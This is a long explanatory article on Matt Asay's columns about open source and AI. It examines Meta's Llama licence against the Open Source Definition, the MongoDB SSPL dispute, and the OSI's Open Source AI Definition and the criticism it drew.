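# Matt Asay on open-source AI, Llama's licence, and open versus closed models

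## Asay's career and his view of open source before Llama (2000s to 2022)

Matt Asay is an American technology columnist and software executive who has written about open source software since the early 2000s. Software is open source when its licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute it for any purpose. Since 2022 Asay has argued, mostly in the trade publication InfoWorld, that this idea fits artificial intelligence poorly, and that developers care less about whether a model meets the formal definition than the definition's defenders suppose. Much of his argument concerns Llama, a family of language models from Meta, the owner of Facebook. Meta lets people download Llama under its own licence, which includes conditions that an open source licence cannot. Asay formed most of his position before Llama existed, in disputes over databases, web companies and cloud services.

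### Career and interests

Asay earned a law degree at Stanford between 1999 and 2002. According to the biography in his 2004 chapter *Open Source and the Commodity Urge*, he spent two of those years on open source licensing with the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and other faculty. As a student he also worked for Lineo, which sold the Linux operating system for electronic devices, and he then joined Novell's Linux business. He later ran the American business of the content management company Alfresco and was chief operating officer of Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux. After two start-ups, he joined the database company MongoDB, then called 10gen.

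Asay then ran developer relations at Adobe for a time. By 2020 he was managing the open source strategy and marketing team at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm, according to a conference profile, All Things Open's *Matt Asay* (2020). Redgate's *Most influential in the database community 2022* lists him as back at MongoDB, in charge of partner marketing. He now works at Oracle as vice president of product marketing for its developer platform, according to a 2026 staff directory entry, The Org's *Matt Asay*. While holding these jobs, he has written columns for CNET, The Register, ReadWrite, TechRepublic and InfoWorld. He is an emeritus board member of the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the US nonprofit that approves open source licences. In a later InfoWorld column, *The future of open source will be messy*, he says he has historically sided with those who leave the meaning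 of "open source" to the OSI.

Asay's jobs at AWS and MongoDB matter most for judging what he writes. AWS rents out hosted versions of databases and other programs that outsiders wrote. MongoDB objected to that practice, and in 2018 it moved its database to a licence that the OSI has never approved. Both companies gain when customers judge software by how easy it is to use and worry little about its licence, which is roughly the view Asay came to hold. He published that view before he joined AWS and before MongoDB changed its licence, so the jobs do not explain its origin, but because of them he has seldom had a commercial reason to doubt it.

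### What an open source licence requires

Since 1998 the OSI has maintained the Open Source Definition (OSD), a list of ten criteria for software licences. Points 5 and 6 forbid discrimination against persons, groups or fields of endeavour, so an open-source licence cannot shut out competitors or companies above a certain size. Point 9 forbids restrictions on other software. Programmers call a program "source-available" when they can read its code, and often use it, but only under restrictions that break one of these rules.

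Licences that pass fall into two families. Permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, set few conditions, so a company may take the code, change it and sell the result as a closed product. Copyleft licences set stricter conditions. The best known is the GNU General Public License (GPL), created by the programmer Richard Stallman. Anyone may copy, change and pass on GPL code, but whoever passes on a changed version must supply its source code and license it under the GPL too. The analyst firm RedMonk says both camps believe in freedom but disagree over what should stay free. Permissive licences favour the next developer's freedom to use the code as they choose, while copyleft keeps the code itself open.

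The copyleft duty begins only when someone hands over a copy. A company that rewrites half of a GPL database and sells copies must give its buyers the rewritten source. If it instead runs the rewritten database on its own servers and rents out access over the internet, no customer receives a copy, and the company can keep its changes private. A variant, the Affero GPL (AGPL), closes part of this gap by requiring anyone who runs a *modified* version for users over a network to offer them the source. A cloud company that runs the program unmodified still does not have to share the billing, backup and monitoring software it builds around it. *Open Source Licensing in the Networked Era* (2014), an article in a Czech law journal, calls the Affero attempt futile for other reasons. It argues that most commercial users have little interest in modifying code, and that an open and flexible architecture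 would protect them better than any licence.

The OSD's rules for programs do not carry over to AI models in any obvious way. The program that runs a large language model is fairly short. The model's abilities come from its weights, the billions of numbers it acquires when a company trains it on enormous amounts of text using thousands of specialised chips. Nobody writes weights by hand or can read them as a programmer reads source code. Someone who has the weights and a suitable computer can run the model and adapt it, but someone who has only the code must pay to train it again. An open-weight model is one whose weights people can download, whatever the licence terms. The owner of a closed model keeps the weights private, and customers' programs send the model requests through an interface called an API.

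### The GPL as a business weapon

Asay started out as a critic of copyleft. In a student paper of May 2001, *Linux and the Death of Innovation*, he attacked the GPL for its effect on Linux and on software generally. He reversed his position in a 2002 paper for Lessig, *A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to the Market*. At Lineo, he had seen electronics companies that once feared the GPL rush to put Linux on their products. He had come to think that the licence fostered innovation, because it gave everyone a common platform that no single company could monopolise.

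By 2004 Asay was enthusiastic about open source. He wrote that year, in a line he revisited twenty years later, that thanks to the GPL the software industry was sitting on "the most exciting IT business model capitalism has ever seen". His 2004 chapter explains the mechanism. A young company releases its product under the GPL, and engineers at large firms download it without asking the purchasing department. Established rivals must then cut their prices or spend heavily to stay ahead on features. They could copy the code, but then they would have to open their own products. Asay thought even a rival willing to do that would gain little, because customers prefer to buy support from the people who wrote the program.

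His main example was the database MySQL, which had 10 million downloads in 2003 and more than 5 million installations by mid-2004. Only about 5,000 users had gone on to buy a contract or licence, roughly one for every thousand installations. Those sales were enough to double revenue to $10 million in 2003. The company spent less than a tenth of that revenue on sales and marketing, while most public software companies spent 45% to 50% of theirs.

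The chapter also discusses a Microsoft survey in which some 60% of the company's customers called access to source code critical, though 95% said they would never look at it and 99% that they would never change it. Asay replied that a right can be valuable to people who never use it. He had recently hired a man to lay cement at his house, and thought the man's price was limited because Asay could have done the job himself. In the same way, a software buyer who could take the code elsewhere gets a better price. Freeware, which costs nothing but keeps its source closed, doesn't give the buyer this leverage.

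A few pages later, Asay noted the gap in copyleft. He wrote that a vendor that runs the software and sells only the service never has to share its changes, and that customers stop caring whether the "guts" are open or closed. In 2004 he listed this as one more business model.

### O'Reilly's reply and "post open source software"

In 2006 Asay publicly accused Google and Yahoo, both of which relied on open source code, of giving too little back. Jeremy Zawodny of Yahoo and Chris DiBona of Google answered him at OSCON, a large open source conference. They said their companies could publish all their code, but outsiders could do little with programs built to run at a scale they couldn't reproduce.

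Tim O'Reilly, the technology publisher behind the conference, took the point further. The software engineer Tim Bray reported in *OSCON* (2006) that O'Reilly told the opening session that software licensing was losing importance as software became a service. O'Reilly also reported Stallman as saying, in effect, that his ideas of freedom did not apply to such services. O'Reilly gave a historical reason in a blog post soon afterwards, quoted at length by jeremy (2006) in *Open Source*. Many early programmers shared source code because, given the way Unix worked, other people needed it to run the program. Nobody needs a copy of a web application, which may run on hundreds of thousands of servers and depend on vast databases and business processes. O'Reilly wrote that handing over a working copy of the largest applications was "no longer possible".

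In 2008 Asay warned that open source could become a "nonrenewable resource" if companies kept consuming it without contributing code or cash. Five years later he withdrew the warning in the *Technology Innovation Management Review* (Asay, 2013), for two reasons. Corporate lawyers feared that GPL code would "taint" their companies' products, so developers had moved to permissive licences. Facebook, followed by Google and Twitter, had also begun to release good software voluntarily. These companies sold advertising and services, so giving code away cost them little. He quoted Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, who had told him in 2009, "There is no upside to pushing freeloaders away."

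RedMonk's figures confirm the licensing trend Asay described. They show that the GPL covered more than two thirds of open source projects for most of a decade before its share gradually declined. But MongoDB, his employer's database and one of the projects he named as signs of a golden age, used the Affero GPL, so his own company had not made the move he was describing.

Some developers seemed to be dropping licences altogether. In September 2012 James Governor, a RedMonk analyst, wrote on Twitter that "younger devs today are about POSS - Post open source software". He said they ignored licences and governance and just put their code on GitHub, the main website for sharing it. This was legally careless, because copyright law gives other people no general permission to reuse unlicensed code. In *Pushing back against licensing and the permission culture* (2013), the lawyer Luis Villa wondered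 if it might also be a deliberate refusal to accept that sharing needs permission.

Asay took up Governor's phrase in a 2014 InfoWorld column, writing that the industry was living through a "post-open source revolution". He thought software had never been so important, while the licence it came under counted for less each year. Within days, Meshed Insights' post *Welcome to the Open Source Golden Age* (2014) replied that "nothing could be further from the truth" and pointed readers to a longer answer by the open source advocate Simon Phipps. On this account, people argued less about licences because the licences worked. A good licence grants permission in advance, so nobody has to negotiate.

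Asay's evidence fits either reading. A developer who installs a program under the MIT licence without thinking about the licence may not care about licensing, or may depend on it completely. Distinguishing the two requires a case in which an owner changes the licence terms of a program that people already use.

### MongoDB changes its licence

On 15 October 2018, while Asay was between his two periods at MongoDB, the company replaced the Affero GPL with its own Server Side Public License (SSPL). The next day it asked the OSI to approve the new licence. Dev Ittycheria, the chief executive, told The Register (2019) that cloud vendors "capture all the value and give nothing back to the community". MongoDB also had its own hosted service, Atlas, to protect. Its technology chief, Eliot Horowitz, wrote to the OSI's review list that the business centred on selling Atlas and subscriptions (Horowitz,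 2019, *Approval*).

The new licence follows the GPL closely except in section 13, which requires anyone who offers the program to others as a service to publish the source code of everything used to run it, including management software, user interfaces, monitoring and backup, so that a stranger could set up the same service. Reviewers objected that a cloud company could hardly comply, since some of that code would be proprietary or under incompatible licences. They also doubted that the clause could satisfy point 9 of the OSD. Tom Callaway of Red Hat, the largest Linux company, called the SSPL "aggressively discriminatory towards a specific class of users", in a statement that Packt Hub's *After Red Hat, Homebrew removes MongoDB from core formulas* reprinted. Red Hat dropped MongoDB in January 2019.

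Horowitz offered a second version in November 2018 and a narrower section 13 in February 2019. On 9 March 2019 he withdrew the SSPL from OSI review. He still maintained that it met the OSD but conceded that it lacked enough community support. The Register later wrote that the OSI had rejected the licence, but the Open Source Initiative's *March 2019 License-Review Summary* (2019) lists it as withdrawn. MongoDB kept the SSPL and agreed to say on its website that the OSI had not approved it.

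The episode counts against the broad claim of 2014, because terms that most developers never read made a major Linux company drop a popular database. It does not count against the narrower claim that most people who use a program do not care about a clause aimed at somebody else, which Asay applied to Llama 2 in July 2023. He also came to think that the OSI had failed to deal with the cloud, and in 2024 he called for a new copyleft licence to fill the gap.

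### "Open source isn't working for AI"

Asay first applied these ideas to AI in an InfoWorld column of 18 July 2022, *Open source isn't working for AI*, which the site GotchaMobi reposted. He began with his defeat in 2006, when he "rightly got smacked down", and argued that AI companies were now in the same position as Google and Yahoo had been then.

He took the technical case from the writer Mike Loukides, who thought only Facebook, OpenAI and Google were pushing the field forward, because only they could run enormous models. Facebook had recently announced that it was sharing one of its models, OPT-175B, for outsiders to study. Loukides wrote that anyone could download the source code, but even universities lacked the hardware to train the model, so they still had to rely on Facebook's account of what it did. Google and OpenAI had the computing power but probably could not reproduce the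 model either, because Facebook had built it closely around its own infrastructure. Asay thought the code was of little use to people without the machines, and he saw no secrecy in this.

Asay concluded that researchers needed enough access to find out where a model succeeds and where it fails. He backed Loukides's proposal that the companies give outside researchers and early adopters free use of their models through public APIs. He admitted that this was not "open source" as many people wanted it, and added, "That's probably OK." He argued that companies open code when it serves them, as Google had done with its machine learning library TensorFlow, which it hoped would bring customers to its cloud. He wrote that it was time to "ditch our binary view of open source" and ask whom each release helps. Asay was working for MongoDB at the time, and a graded scale of openness favours a company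 with a source-available licence more than the OSD does.

Asay's 2004 chapter contains a good objection to the proposal. A free API is much like freeware. It costs nothing, but the owner can change the model, limit the questions or end the access, and the user has nothing to take elsewhere. Asay could reply that the right to leave helps only people who can use it, and that hardly anyone could run a model of that size, but his earlier argument did not depend on every customer being able to do the work themselves. One rival with the right equipment is enough to hold down a price, and in 2022 several cloud companies had plenty of it.

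The column also conflates two different obstacles. Loukides was writing about reproducing a model, which means training it from scratch, and very few organisations could afford that in 2022. Running or adapting a finished model takes far less computing power but requires access to its weights. Asay discussed source code, infrastructure and APIs, but not weights.

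## Llama 2 and the claim that the licensing war is over (2023)

On 18 July 2023, a year after Asay argued that outsiders could do little with a large model, Meta released Llama 2, which ordinary companies could download and build on. Meta had limited its predecessor, released that February, to research. It charged nothing for commercial use of Llama 2, and Microsoft and Amazon offered hosted versions, according to Axios' *Meta releases latest AI model for commercial use* (2023).

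Meta advertised Llama 2 as open source. *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print* (Robison, 2023) quoted Nathan Lambert, a research scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, who described it more carefully as "not a fully open source system" but a far more open release of a leading language model than the field had seen in years.

### The licence clause by clause

Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* grants a free, worldwide right to use, copy, change and pass on the model. Under section 2, however, a company must ask Meta for a separate licence if it and its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the release, and Meta may refuse at its "sole discretion". Daring Fireball's *Facebook Releases Llama 2 Under an 'Open for Everyone Other Than Really Large Rivals' License* (2023) put Apple, Google, Amazon, Microsoft,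 Snap and Telegram above that threshold and Twitter below it. By that count, Amazon and Microsoft could host Llama 2 only because Meta agreed. The clause breaks point 5 of the Open Source Definition (OSD), which bars discrimination against persons or groups.

Meta counts users only once, at Llama 2's release, so a company that was small in June 2023 keeps its rights to the model however large it becomes. Vaughan-Nichols (2023), in *Meta can call Llama 2 open source as much as it likes*, quoted Stefano Maffulli, the OSI's executive director, who mistakenly thought the clause would also apply to a start-up that later "grows as big" as Google or Amazon. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, took the fixed date as evidence that Meta was aiming at existing rivals. Its post *If it's not fully closed ML, it's open* described the clause as "surely a competitive play", perhaps against Snap and Telegram.

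Users of every size must follow Meta's Acceptable Use Policy. Much of it covers crimes such as terrorism and child abuse, but it also bans uses involving the military, controlled drugs and the operation of critical infrastructure, which Meta lists as activities that risk death or injury. Users may not generate spam or defamatory statements, or pass off Llama's output as human writing. These limits break point 6 of the OSD, which forbids restrictions on fields of endeavour.

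In *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* (2023), the Open Source Initiative (OSI) explained why it rejects even well-meant limits on how software is used. It argued that nobody can foresee what software will be good for, and that Linux came to be used in medical devices and rockets because its licence allowed any use. Work on controlled substances or infrastructure could also be highly beneficial. The OSI objected even to requiring users to obey the law, since laws conflict between countries and some are unjust.

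The remaining restriction, section 1.b.v, bars anyone from using Llama 2, or anything it generates, to improve any other large language model. Developers often have a strong model write thousands of sample answers and then train a smaller, cheaper model on them. If the strong model is Llama 2, the smaller one has to be a version of Llama 2 as well. Like the use policy, this restriction conflicts with point 6 because it prohibits a kind of work, though the OSI's statement did not mention the clause.

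Meta later dropped the ban on improving other models, which does not appear in the *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* of 2024. The use policy and the 700 million threshold remain there and in the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* of 2025. The threshold applies to a company's user count on each version's release date, so a company that passed it between 2023 and 2025 may keep using Llama 2 but must ask Meta for permission to use Llama 4. In *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, the Open Source Initiative complained that newer versions also excluded people in the European Union. It added that all the earlier restrictions remained, overlooking the end of the training ban.

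### Asay's case for "open enough"

Asay's InfoWorld column *The open source licensing war is over* appeared in the same month as Llama 2. He accepted that the model was not open source under the OSD and that the people telling Meta to stop using the term were right, "in a pedantic sort of way", but he compared them to Rambo, still fighting after the war had ended. He wrote that developers had been choosing software that was "open enough" for years.

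Asay's first evidence was GitHub. When James Governor spoke of "post open source software" in 2012, commenters predicted that sharing code without licences would end badly. Asay replied that millions of unlicensed repositories had since appeared without bringing on a dark age. He also pointed to the twenty-year shift towards permissive licences. He concluded from both that the licence had only ever been a way to get good software without involving the purchasing department or, usually, the lawyers.

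The GitHub repositories show that many people who publish code are careless about licensing, but not what a business will accept in software it depends on. The movement towards permissive licences is worse for Asay's case, because MIT and Apache 2.0 satisfy every point of the Open Source Definition. Developers who left the GPL for them were choosing fewer conditions, while Meta's licence adds conditions that neither the GPL nor MIT contains.

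Asay also cited a survey from his time at AWS that asked developers how they judged a cloud provider's leadership in open source. Contributing code to well-known projects did not make the top three criteria. The most important was that the provider "makes it easy to deploy my preferred open source software in the cloud". Asay doesn't give the survey's date, sample size, list of options or exact wording, so it is unclear how far the result applies beyond the people AWS asked. The survey also concerned the choice of a cloud provider, and its top criterion assumes that developers already have preferred open source software. The result doesn't show whether they would be just as happy with software under a licence like Llama's.

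*What do developers value in open source* (Stephens, 2020) gives a more mixed picture, based on a survey of more than 17,000 developers in 159 countries. Respondents agreed most with statements about collaborating with a community and building software that outlasts its originator. Professionals also cared about cost and about avoiding dependence on one vendor. A program can outlast its owner only if the licence lets other people carry it on, so these developers valued something that licences provide, even if they never read one. Other results favour Asay. North American developers valued contributing less than the average respondent did, and a majority agreed with few of the reasons listed.

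The reception of Llama 2 supports Asay better than either survey does. Barr (2023), in *Meta made its Llama 2 AI model open-source because 'Zuck has balls'*, described it as a "huge hit" with AI developers by October 2023. *LLaMA2 isn't "Open Source"*, an essay by a founder of an open source company who also invests in the field, shared Asay's indifference to the label, arguing that the misuse of the term did not matter. Even Vaughan-Nichols, who accused Meta of "open source washing", allowed that this degree of openness might be enough for many developers.

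### A small firm under the Llama 2 licence

Asay ended by asking whether Llama 2 was open enough to give 99.999% of developers "unfettered access", and answered yes. The figure is rhetorical, since even if the world had 100 million developers, only 1,000 would be left out, and Google alone employs far more than that.

The column also misstates Llama 2's licence. In the text as a blog reposted it, Asay writes that the only restriction is that "it can't be used for commercial purposes". Commercial use was the main thing Meta had just allowed. It is unclear whether InfoWorld corrected the sentence. A ban on commercial use would make his conclusion false, since most professional developers work on commercial products. The real terms suit his argument much better. The mistake also illustrates a drawback of custom licences. Developers only need to learn a standard licence like MIT once, because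 its terms are the same in every program, whereas they have to learn each custom licence separately. Asay misdescribed this one despite having a law degree and having written about licensing for two decades.

Access isn't unfettered for people far below the threshold either. Suppose a firm of ten people sells customer-service software to small shops and uses Llama 2 to draft replies to shoppers' emails. It will never have 700 million users, but the use policy forbids presenting output as human-generated, so the firm may not let the program sign its messages "Anna from support". If a shop asks for a feature that writes promotional emails to its whole mailing list, the firm also has to decide whether Meta would call that spam. Karen Sandler, executive director of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports free software projects, said in The Register that the prohibitions seemed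 so broad that a mass email might count as spam, and critical writing as defamation.

A year later the firm wants to cut its computing bill. It has saved 50,000 good replies from Llama 2 and would like to use them to train a smaller model from another developer. The training clause forbids this. If the firm goes ahead anyway, Meta may end the licence, and the firm must then delete the model its product runs on. With a model under MIT or Apache 2.0, it could have done all of these things without asking permission.

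Meta would probably never find out about a breach of the Llama 2 licence. Axios' *Meta's double-headed Llama* (2023) noted the day after the release that the use policy could be hard to enforce once the code was out. The terms are more likely to cause trouble for a firm using Llama when a big customer, or a company that wants to buy the firm, sends lawyers to check what it depends on. Large companies do check licence terms, and SK Telecom's *Llama 2 Community License Guide* is one example. This compliance document from the South Korean mobile operator classes the licence as proprietary and explains how to count monthly active users. Asay had praised open source for letting developers get software without the legal department, but the Llama licence has terms for that department to review.

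Vague licence wording can also deter companies from using software at all. In Changelog's podcast *Open source is at a crossroads*, the hosts recalled JSHint, a popular tool for finding mistakes in JavaScript code. Its licence was the MIT licence plus a sentence telling people to use the software for good and not evil. The project struggled to win adoption until a new maintainer tracked down past contributors and got their agreement to remove the sentence.

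The small firm is still better off with Llama 2 than with a closed model. Interconnects pointed out that OpenAI's terms of service contained a similar restriction on training, and a customer who uses a model through an API doesn't get a copy of the weights. "Open enough" is therefore a fair description of Llama 2 compared with OpenAI's models, but a poor one compared with Linux, which the firm can use for anything.

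### Whether the name matters

Asay ended by going further than his point about access. "Is it 'open source'?" he asked. "The question doesn't really matter." Erica Brescia, a managing director at the venture capital firm Redpoint, clearly thought it did, as she asked how Meta and Microsoft could justify the term without an OSI-approved licence. Vaughan-Nichols thought the leaders of such companies simply saw the phrase as "marketing jargon", and did not believe Meta and Microsoft were deliberately attacking the definition.

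In August 2023, the analyst firm Forrester cited Asay's column by name in *Open Source Under Attack* and disagreed with it. Companies such as Meta plainly want the average developer to see their software as open source, because the term carries goodwill that other people's projects earned. If the term were worthless, Meta would have lost nothing by dropping it. Forrester proposed calling such software "ajar source".

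That shows the name is valuable to Meta, but Meta may have wanted the approval of politicians and journalists as much as that of programmers. Widder, Whittaker and West (2023), in *Open (For Business)*, also found that companies used "open" in AI more often as aspiration or marketing than as a technical description, and that the field had no agreed definition of the word. The lack of a definition gives Asay a partial defence, since nobody had yet settled what an open source model would have to include. It doesn't help with Llama 2's licence, which would fail the OSD even if it covered an ordinary program.

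Stephen O'Grady, Governor's colleague and a co-founder of RedMonk, gave the most direct answer on 3 August. RedMonk's *Why Open Source Matters* (2023) opens with Asay's last line and agrees that developers have never particularly cared about licensing. Like Asay's critics in 2014, O'Grady thought developers could safely ignore it because the OSD already rules out terms that would hurt them, such as limits on a company's users or revenue. On the Changelog podcast, where he called Asay's argument "nonsense", he added that a developer at a start-up may not know the company's revenue, and so could not tell whether a licence's revenue limit applied.

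O'Grady compared Asay's reasoning to saying that climate change doesn't matter because citizens don't care about it. The comparison is imperfect because common usage determines what a term means, while public opinion doesn't determine whether climate change matters. If enough developers call Llama open source, the meaning of the term will change. But that change would leave the developers Asay describes worse off. Those who install anything labelled "open source" without reading the licence will have to start reading it once the term also covers licences with user limits and lists of banned activities.

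O'Grady conceded that a single restricted project does little damage, but he worried about what would happen if every vendor imposed similar restrictions. He asked readers to imagine a Linux that Facebook could use but Amazon, Google and Microsoft could not. Software built from many components would inherit a different set of limits from each. He disclosed that those three companies were RedMonk customers and Meta was not, which matters because Meta's threshold was aimed at companies of their size. Still, a small firm combining the same components would face the same mix of limits. The argument's weakness in 2023 was that it was a forecast, and one popular model could not show whether the rest of the industry would follow Meta.

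Another dispute that August suggested that some developers do care about licences. HashiCorp moved Terraform, a widely used tool for setting up cloud infrastructure, from an open source licence to the Business Source License, which bars its use in competing products. A group of users started a rival version from the old code. One of them, Josh Padnick, had told Changelog that they would never have invested so heavily in Terraform if it had carried the new licence from the start. People who contribute to a program or build a business on it have more to lose from a change of terms than people who only install it, but Asay doesn't distinguish between them in his column.

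Asay took HashiCorp's side in *HashiCorp's software license turns realpolitik*. According to the summary above the column, the new licence would "force big vendors to become better partners". A licence could do that only if its terms mattered a great deal to the companies bound by them.

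## The dispute over who defines open source AI (2024)

In July 2023 Asay wrote that it didn't really matter whether Llama was open source. By 1 January 2024, when InfoWorld published his column *Open source needs to catch up in 2024*, he wanted a new definition of the term. According to the summary on the Open Source Initiative (OSI) *Publication* page for InfoWorld, cloud and AI had both "outstripped open source licenses". Over the following year, Asay changed his mind about whether the OSI should have the final say on the new definition.

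### Waiting for the OSI

Asay returned to the subject that spring, soon after the database company Redis changed its licence. He wrote that there was no such thing as "open source AI", though some people pretended there was. He quoted Mike Linksvayer, GitHub's head of developer policy, who said the term had no settled definition, and Stefano Maffulli of the OSI, who said licences needed rethinking for AI. The OSI hoped to offer guidance by October, and Asay thought anyone who claimed to be certain before then was bluffing.

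Asay did not expect the guidance to be radical. He predicted that the OSI would keep forbidding discrimination against fields of endeavour while it worked out how to apply the OSD to training data and weights. That prediction undercuts his warning about certainty, at least for Llama. In spring 2024 nobody could say for sure what a company had to publish for its model to count as open source. But if the ban on discrimination stayed, Llama's licence would not qualify, and people had good grounds for saying so.

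In another column that spring, Asay raised cost as a separate obstacle. He cited estimates that OpenAI spent $78 million training GPT-4 and Google $191 million training Gemini Ultra, and he compared open AI code to a museum exhibit that visitors can see but not use. As in his 2022 column, he confused training a model with running one. Llama's users didn't pay to train it, and they had downloaded Llama models more than 300 million times by August 2024, according to The Economist's *Mark Zuckerberg and Meta's beef with the open-source AI community*.

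### A copyleft licence for the cloud

That spring, Asay mainly wanted the OSI to approve a new or updated copyleft licence that would work for software people use over the internet, a request that had little to do with AI. The GPL was no longer effective for such software, and he called the Affero GPL a poor compromise that neither protected users' freedom nor gave companies the confidence to adopt it. He blamed the OSI's inaction for driving "so many companies" to source-available licences.

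He also objected to the way the OSI judges licences. He was convinced that the OSI would reject the GPL if a company wrote it today, word for word, because people would suspect the company's motives. He thought only the text should count, since a licence outlasts the intentions of whoever wrote it.

The lawyer Kyle Mitchell gives this some support in *Intolerance Copyleft Definition* (2023), which described the OSD as so vague on contested points that the winners of any argument can find a passage to justify the result. But reviewers of MongoDB's SSPL had objected to its text as well as to the company's motives. The OSI has also approved a copyleft licence that reaches network services, the Cryptographic Autonomy License. Anyone who runs a service on software under that licence must let users take a copy of their own data in a form they can use with their own copy of the program, according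 to a reader's comment on Brockmeier's *OSI board AMA at All Things Open* (2024). Asay didn't say how much of a cloud company's software his proposed licence would cover, which was the issue over which the SSPL had failed.

His two spring columns are also inconsistent about the size of the problem. In the one on training costs, he counted 14 cases of a single company moving a project to a new licence, among more than 10,000 companies, and said this made people's concerns "seem silly". If 14 cases are too few to worry about, they are weak evidence that the OSI failed to deal with cloud computing. He disclosed that he worked for one of the companies concerned, MongoDB, which would have got what it asked for in 2018 if the OSI had approved a licence for hosted software.

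### What the Open Source AI Definition requires

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) released version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition on 28 October 2024. It builds on point 2 of the Open Source Definition, which requires a program to come with its source code in the form a programmer would prefer for changing it. Nobody had agreed on the equivalent for an AI system, and the OSI settled on the weights, the code and information about the training data.

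Developers must release the weights on terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. They must also publish the complete code for training and running it, including the code that filtered the data. They must give enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. To do this, they must describe all of the data, explain how they obtained, selected and labelled it, and say where others can get any that is public or for sale.

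The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* explain why it doesn't require developers to share all their training data. The law often lets developers train on material they may not pass on, and the meaning of "public domain" varies from country to country. A hospital, for example, might train a diagnostic model on its patients' scans but have no right to publish them. Under the OSAID, it can still call the model open source if it describes the scans well enough for another hospital to assemble a matching set from its own patients. Developers must still share the data they legally can. The OSI feared that a stricter rule would confine open source AI to a tiny niche. Volunteers who examined existing systems had also suggested that the training and data-processing code mattered more than the data to someone modifying a model.

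The volunteers passed Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5. They thought BLOOM, Starcoder2 and Falcon would probably pass if their owners changed the licence terms. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. The OSI says these results are not certifications, and it will not review individual models.

Llama lacks some of the required parts, since Meta publishes neither its training code nor the required account of the data. Its licence also limits who may use the model and for what. Brockmeier reported that Pamela Chestek, an OSI board member, said the day after the release that a commercial limit is enough to disqualify a model, without any need to "get into the weeds" about data. Llama would therefore still fail even if Meta published all its training data.

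Meta immediately rejected the definition, according to SiliconANGLE's *OSI clarifies what makes AI systems open-source* (2024). The Economist had described Meta's objections in August, when the OSI issued a draft. Meta thought a yes-or-no test was unsuitable for something as costly and complex as a large language model, and pointed out that none of the few models that complied was state of the art.

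### Too lax, too early or not needed

Meta thought the definition was too strict, while many open source veterans thought it was too lax. Bradley Kühn (2024), in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, argued that the public cannot reproduce a system, as science requires, if its makers withhold the training data. Kühn, who writes for the Software Freedom Conservancy, blamed the OSI's belief that a definition was pointless if no existing system could meet it. He thought this let the first companies in the field set the standard. He admitted that he didn't know whether open source AI must use only public, freely licensed data, and he thought a good answer might take a decade. He wanted the OSI to reissue the definition as recommendations.

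Tom Callaway of AWS, who had attacked the SSPL while at Red Hat, wrote that the OSAID "damages every established understanding" of open source, as quoted in The New Stack's *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (2024). In ADMIN Magazine's *Open Source AI Definition Now Available* (2024), Ayah Bdeir of Mozilla defended the compromise, saying it asks for more information about training data than many supposedly open models provide.

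OSI board members said at the All Things Open conference that they could not have delayed the definition. Tracy Hinds, the chair, said people had demanded one. Sayeed Choudhury added that governments were about to regulate "open source AI" without defining it. Thierry Carrez said that rebuilding a model was not a practical goal if only a handful of companies and governments could afford to do it. Choudhury called the definition stable but not permanent. Kühn doubted that the OSI could tighten it later, because companies that had come to rely on version 1.0 would resist losing the label.

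Stephen O'Grady of RedMonk, who had defended the OSD against Asay the year before, didn't want the OSI to define open source AI. In *The Narrows Bridge* (2024), published six days before the OSAID, he wrote that source code is to an AI project roughly what apples are to an apple pie. He argued that any definition covering the whole project would need compromises over data, which the OSI would have to explain at length, while its critics could simply say that open source now allowed secrets. People might then lose faith in the OSD as well. O'Grady also doubted that a new definition would restrain Meta, which had ignored the old one. He proposed a new name instead, as vendors who wanted commercial restrictions on their code had recently done with "Fair Source". He accused unnamed columnists of "victim blaming" for holding the OSI responsible for Meta's behaviour, a position Asay came close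 to soon afterwards.

Mitchell, in *Open Source When We Say So*, complained instead that the OSAID requires "OSI-approved" terms rather than open ones. The OSD never mentions the OSI, so a new licence that met its ten points was open source whether or not the OSI had reviewed it. Under the OSAID, a developer who releases everything under a new licence that allows any use must still wait for the OSI's approval. Sam Johnston went further in an essay covered in Gall's *The Open Source AI Definition* (2024), arguing that the OSI lacked the competence to define open source AI.

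A year later FOSS Force asked two early critics whether they had changed their minds, and neither had. Bruce Perens, who wrote the original OSD, said the OSI had hoped to reduce false claims of openness, yet its own anniversary report still named such claims as the problem. He added that most AI vendors had not accepted the OSI's authority. Amanda Brock, the head of OpenUK and a former OSI board member, had seen a Meta-sponsored report with made-up definitions of both open source AI and open source software. She blamed the OSI for reopening the question, and preferred to apply existing definitions to each component of an AI system separately.

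Governments have not treated the OSAID as final either. According to RedMonk, the G7 countries said in 2026 that the meaning of open source AI is contested and that openness is a matter of degree. Asay had urged a graded view of openness in 2022.

### "Hard to blame them"

Asay assessed the OSAID in *The future of open source will be messy*, around the end of 2024. The OSI had kept its ban on discrimination, as he had predicted, but he wrote that open source AI still had no settled definition and that the OSI was "playing catch-up". He argued that Meta would not let the OSI police the term in a field where Meta was the expert.

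In the spring he had told people to wait for the OSI's answer. Once it came, he no longer thought Meta should have to accept it, despite his history of deferring to the OSI. He also gave the label more weight than he had in 2023. Meta's insistence on the term "open source" and OpenAI's choice of name suggested to him that openness does matter. He still thought developers wanted software that was easy to get and worked, and that they would use Llama for as long as it gave them a fast route to AI applications. This time he described Llama's user threshold correctly, calling it a "meaningless footnote" for 99.99% of developers using the model, but he left out the use policy, which binds all of them.

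Asay found it hard to be angry with Meta because it had released PyTorch, React and Cassandra as open source. Those projects earn Meta some goodwill, but they also show that it knows how to release software under a licence the OSI accepts.

Asay defended Meta mainly by comparing AI with the cloud. He argued that the OSI had been too slow to deal with hosted software, so the big cloud vendors took from open source without giving enough back. He wrote that it was "hard to blame" Meta if it wouldn't let that happen in AI.

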